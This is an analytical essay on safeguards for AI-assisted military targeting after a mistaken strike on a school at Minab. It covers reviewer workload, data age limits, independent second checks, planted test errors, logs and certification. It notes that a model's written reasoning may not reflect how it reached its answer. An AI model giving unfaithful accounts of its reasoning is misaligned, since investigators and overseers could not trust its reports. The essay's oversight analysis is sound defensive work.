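| 10 minutes | 1,152 | 18 | 87 |
| 30 minutes | 384 | 53 | 261 |

The last two columns use figures Katrina Manson gave GZERO Media (2026). Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and about 5,000 afterwards. Manson added that the ability to cross-check was eroding. The table suggests that a large military could staff even 5,000 ten-minute checks a day, though it would have to find and train the reviewers.

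Ukraine faces a similar volume, as its Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* asks at what point human validation becomes a fiction. Checking 12,000 assets at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours. Fifteen people on the same shifts could do that each week, but validation would become a fiction if only two or three people had to do it.

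The main evidence for minimum review times comes from the experiments in which people under time pressure accepted more bad advice. Nobody appears to have tested a minimum time in a targeting staff. Reviewers can also easily get around one by opening a file and waiting. A requirement to take specific actions, such as opening the latest image and recording its date, would be harder to evade. A cap on volume should apply to strikes as well as reviews, because otherwise a command could strike the remaining targets without reviewing them.

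### Matching the review to the stakes

A fixed minimum review time gives an isolated radar as much attention as a building in a town. For example, a staff with 10,500 minutes to check 1,000 targets could spend ten and a half minutes on each. In the same total time, it could instead spend an hour on each of the 100 most dangerous cases and five minutes on each of the other 900.

The difficulty is choosing the 100. If the staff sorts targets by their official category, a school listed as a naval building goes into the five-minute group. The staff has to sort by facts that don't depend on the category, such as the distance to the nearest houses, the age of the latest image and whether the site has separate entrances from the street. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would instead require humans to carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage. That avoids mistakes in sorting, but it takes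 far more time and may leave too little for the hardest cases.

US practice includes deeper reviews, but people have to ask for them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers normally look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they send the target to computer vision software that compares satellite images for changes. Running the software on every planned target, not just those a reviewer has flagged, would take mostly computer time and would probably catch more.

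Another procedure, target vetting, is optional and checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes a former intelligence official who found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting in the first strikes of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone requested vetting before the attack on Minab. Making it mandatory for buildings near homes would remove that uncertainty and do little to delay urgent strikes, because most such buildings are known long in advance.

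The Decoder credits its story to the Los Angeles Times. But it also says the Defense Intelligence Agency was answering questions from Bloomberg, so the story probably comes from the same Bloomberg reporting as Manson's account of the unconnected databases.

### Age limits on data

An age limit addresses outdated target records. The US military apparently had one. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The analyst alleged that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and updated even those much more slowly than the rules required. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the years of missed corrections at Minab.

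Even full compliance with a rule to check targets every five years would leave many errors. Suppose 2% of listed buildings change from military to civilian use each year. If staff last checked all 1,000 targets on a list five years ago, about 96 would now be wrong, compared with about two if they had checked within the past month. The 2% is hypothetical, but at any plausible rate a check shortly before the strike removes most of the errors that the five-year rule allows.

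The time limit has to run from the date of the observation. Otherwise a reviewer can look at a seven-year-old image, confirm the entry and restart the time limit. A warning alone is not enough, since commanders reportedly ignored the alerts that The New Arab described. A stronger rule would stop the software from turning an expired record into a strike order until someone adds newer evidence.

This could take minutes if a recent image is available, or days if a satellite has to take one. Peacetime reviews would take more work. If 200,000 targets each needed two hours every four years, they would require nearly 60 full-time analysts. That is a modest number for the Pentagon, but better software would also help. The Decoder reports that an automated replacement for the official target database is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the replacement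 project or its predecessor as early as 2020.

### A second source and a first opinion

A second source catches errors that the first cannot reveal. It helps only if it is independent, as the ground radars were in 1983, when they showed Petrov no missiles. For a building, the second source could be a new image, a local contact or a public map. A web search takes a few minutes and might have been enough at Minab. Targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps and alerting a person to any mismatch.

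Public maps can be wrong, and an enemy could label an ammunition depot as a school, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal of the target. The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan, which officials had sidelined before the war, could have provided better evidence. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the plan called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. Current and former officials told Allam that the plan would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm, but there is no comparison of similar strikes with and without it.

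Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's label protects against anchoring. Of these safeguards, it has the best experimental support, but the evidence comes only from online volunteers, who needed about a third more time. A reviewer might look at a recent image without a label and write down what the building appears to be. If the image shows a playground, the reviewer has a fair chance of answering "school". The method suits planned targets better than sudden alerts, because in an alert people are looking only because the software has marked something. It also fails if the image is old.

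### Planted errors

Reviewers find it hard to stay alert when real errors are rare. A headquarters could insert false targets into the queue and record how many the reviewers reject. Airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

Planted errors would also let commanders estimate how many wrong targets reviewers approve, a measurement they currently lack. If reviewers rejected 120 of 200 planted errors, they caught 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If they also rejected 30 wrong targets that had not been planted, there were probably about 50 such targets in total, and reviewers approved about 20 of them. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would grow to more than 20 points, so a small unit would need to collect results over several weeks.

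Comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch on quiet and busy days would show when the pace becomes too high. If reviewers catch 60% at 20 targets an hour but only 25% at 60 an hour, a commander could use that evidence to cap the number of targets reviewed each hour. Planting one error in every 50 items would add only about 2% to the workload.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, and a planted target that slips through could become a real order. To prevent that, designers would have to give each planted target coordinates that no weapon will accept and remove it before the order stage. An exercise is the safest place to start. Airport experience makes the method promising, but there is no published trial in a military targeting staff.

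### Logs, training and certification

Logs can show after a strike which records the reviewer opened, how long each step took, which version of the model produced the recommendation and who changed any threshold. Software can collect this automatically, so it takes almost none of the reviewers' time. Logs cannot stop a bad strike in progress, but logs that an independent investigator could read would have settled much of the dispute over Minab.

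They are less useful for explaining why a model recommended something. Chapa told Congress that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, and that people may struggle to reconstruct a recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to preserve a model's written reasoning, but investigators should treat it as one piece of evidence, since it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Saving the exact inputs and the model version is more dependable, because investigators can run the case again and change one input at a time.

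A log also has little effect if only the command that made the mistake reads it. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause would hinder a campaign under way, but it could be limited to the kind of target involved, such as buildings with no image from the past year, while other strikes continue.

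Training addresses the misplaced trust that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. Most of the work is done before an operation, but there is little direct evidence that training reduces automation bias. Chapa called for specialised training for people who work with targeting systems. Certification would go further by requiring reviewers to show they can find errors, for example by rejecting a set share of planted ones under a realistic workload. Commanders should take part too, because they set the workload.

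Certification should cover the software as well as its users. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that nobody can reliably predict how learned software will behave outside its training conditions. Software certified on desert imagery should therefore have to pass a new test in a snowy region before its certificate applies there.

Staffing may be the hardest part. Fewer people will be able to recognise a badly made target file if fewer learn to build one by hand. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career field and could barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. The Senate's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills".

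### Central Command's changes after Minab

US Central Command has adopted some of these ideas. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven to change the software in dozens of ways. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

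The Yeshiva World names Bloomberg as its source for testimony by Admiral Cooper, who said the Minab incident "correlated" with a US attack. The details about Maven most likely come from Bloomberg too, because its September investigation also described a new function for finding inconsistencies. These accounts therefore probably rest on one original report. The command has not published the new procedures. It is not publicly known whether analysts must resolve a flag before a strike, how old an image may be, or how many bad targets the changes have caught.

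Maven cannot correct the official database. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the school from one strike list, the old entry may stay in the database and reappear on another list a year later. A useful procedure would require the analyst to send the correction to the office that owns the record and keep the flag active until that office responds.

### When a second AI check repeats the first error

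A second AI check can find errors that people overlook, but its value depends on what information it uses. Suppose 1,000 targets include 20 wrongly listed as military, 12 because the record is out of date and eight for other reasons. The first check uses the record, so it misses all 12 outdated cases and catches six of the other eight.

| Second check | Stale cases left | Other errors left | Wrong targets left |
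|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| A different model that reads the same record | 12 | 0.5 on average | 12.5 |
| A model that catches 75% of errors by examining a new image | 3 | 0.5 on average | 3.5 |

A second model from another company adds little if it uses the same outdated entry as the first. New evidence helps more, even if the same company built both models. Different models can also share a weakness, such as mistaking a good decoy for a launcher, because developers trained them on similar pictures. A language model that is given the first model's conclusion may simply repeat it, so the second check should be done without the first model's label.

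An armed force can measure how independent two checks are by running both on targets whose true use it knows. If each check misses 20% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors will get past both. If the second check misses 90% of the errors that the first missed, 18% will get past both, and the second check adds very little. Reporting each check's accuracy separately would hide this difference.

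Maven's new check could be independent when it compares the official record with a current image or a school's website. It would be much weaker if it used three reports that had copied the record, or an image as old as the record.

False alarms need not be a serious problem. If the image check wrongly flagged 5% of the 980 correct targets and caught 15 of the 20 wrong ones, it would produce 64 flags. Only about a quarter of them would be right, but at ten minutes each, one person could review them all in less than 11 hours. A detector this imprecise would be dangerous for nominating targets but well worth using to stop strikes.

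The greater risk is that reviewers may treat an unflagged target as cleared. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to catch stale intelligence when it did not yet have a function for doing so. The display should therefore distinguish "checked against an image from yesterday" from "no recent image available", and people should continue to examine a sample of unflagged targets.

### The cost of waiting

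Military leaders have a serious objection to such safeguards, because a launcher that escapes during a check may kill people. Extra approvals can also keep a junior officer from taking the initiative when there is a chance to act. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Supporters fear that new rules would undo much of that gain.

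The strength of the objection depends on the target. The figures below are invented and are for a ten-minute check that catches 60% of errors, in a force where 3% of targets are wrong.

| | Launcher preparing to fire | Building in an old record |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that waiting allows an enemy attack | 5% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in such an attack | 10 | 10 |
| Expected deaths from waiting | 0.5 | 0.01 |
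| Deaths if the target is wrong | 8 | 50 |
| Expected deaths the check prevents | 0.14 | 0.9 |

A human check would lead to deaths if it delayed the response to an urgent threat, but it would save lives when the target is a building. The rules should therefore exempt urgent threats under conditions that commanders set in advance, as air defence crews already do, and keep longer checks for buildings.

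A faster campaign may also bring less benefit than commanders expect. Steven Feldstein, who testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). O'Connor writes that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began. These continued attacks make it harder to argue that hitting 1,000 targets on the first day justified any loss of accuracy, though they don't prove that slower targeting would have worked better.

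Checks could limit a unit's initiative if each one requires permission from a distant headquarters, but this is less of a concern if the unit has the recent image, the original reports and the authority to use them. A commander could also be allowed to skip a check in an emergency if the software records the commander's name and a one-line reason. Recording this would take perhaps 20 seconds, and someone outside the chain of command could review the reasons each week.
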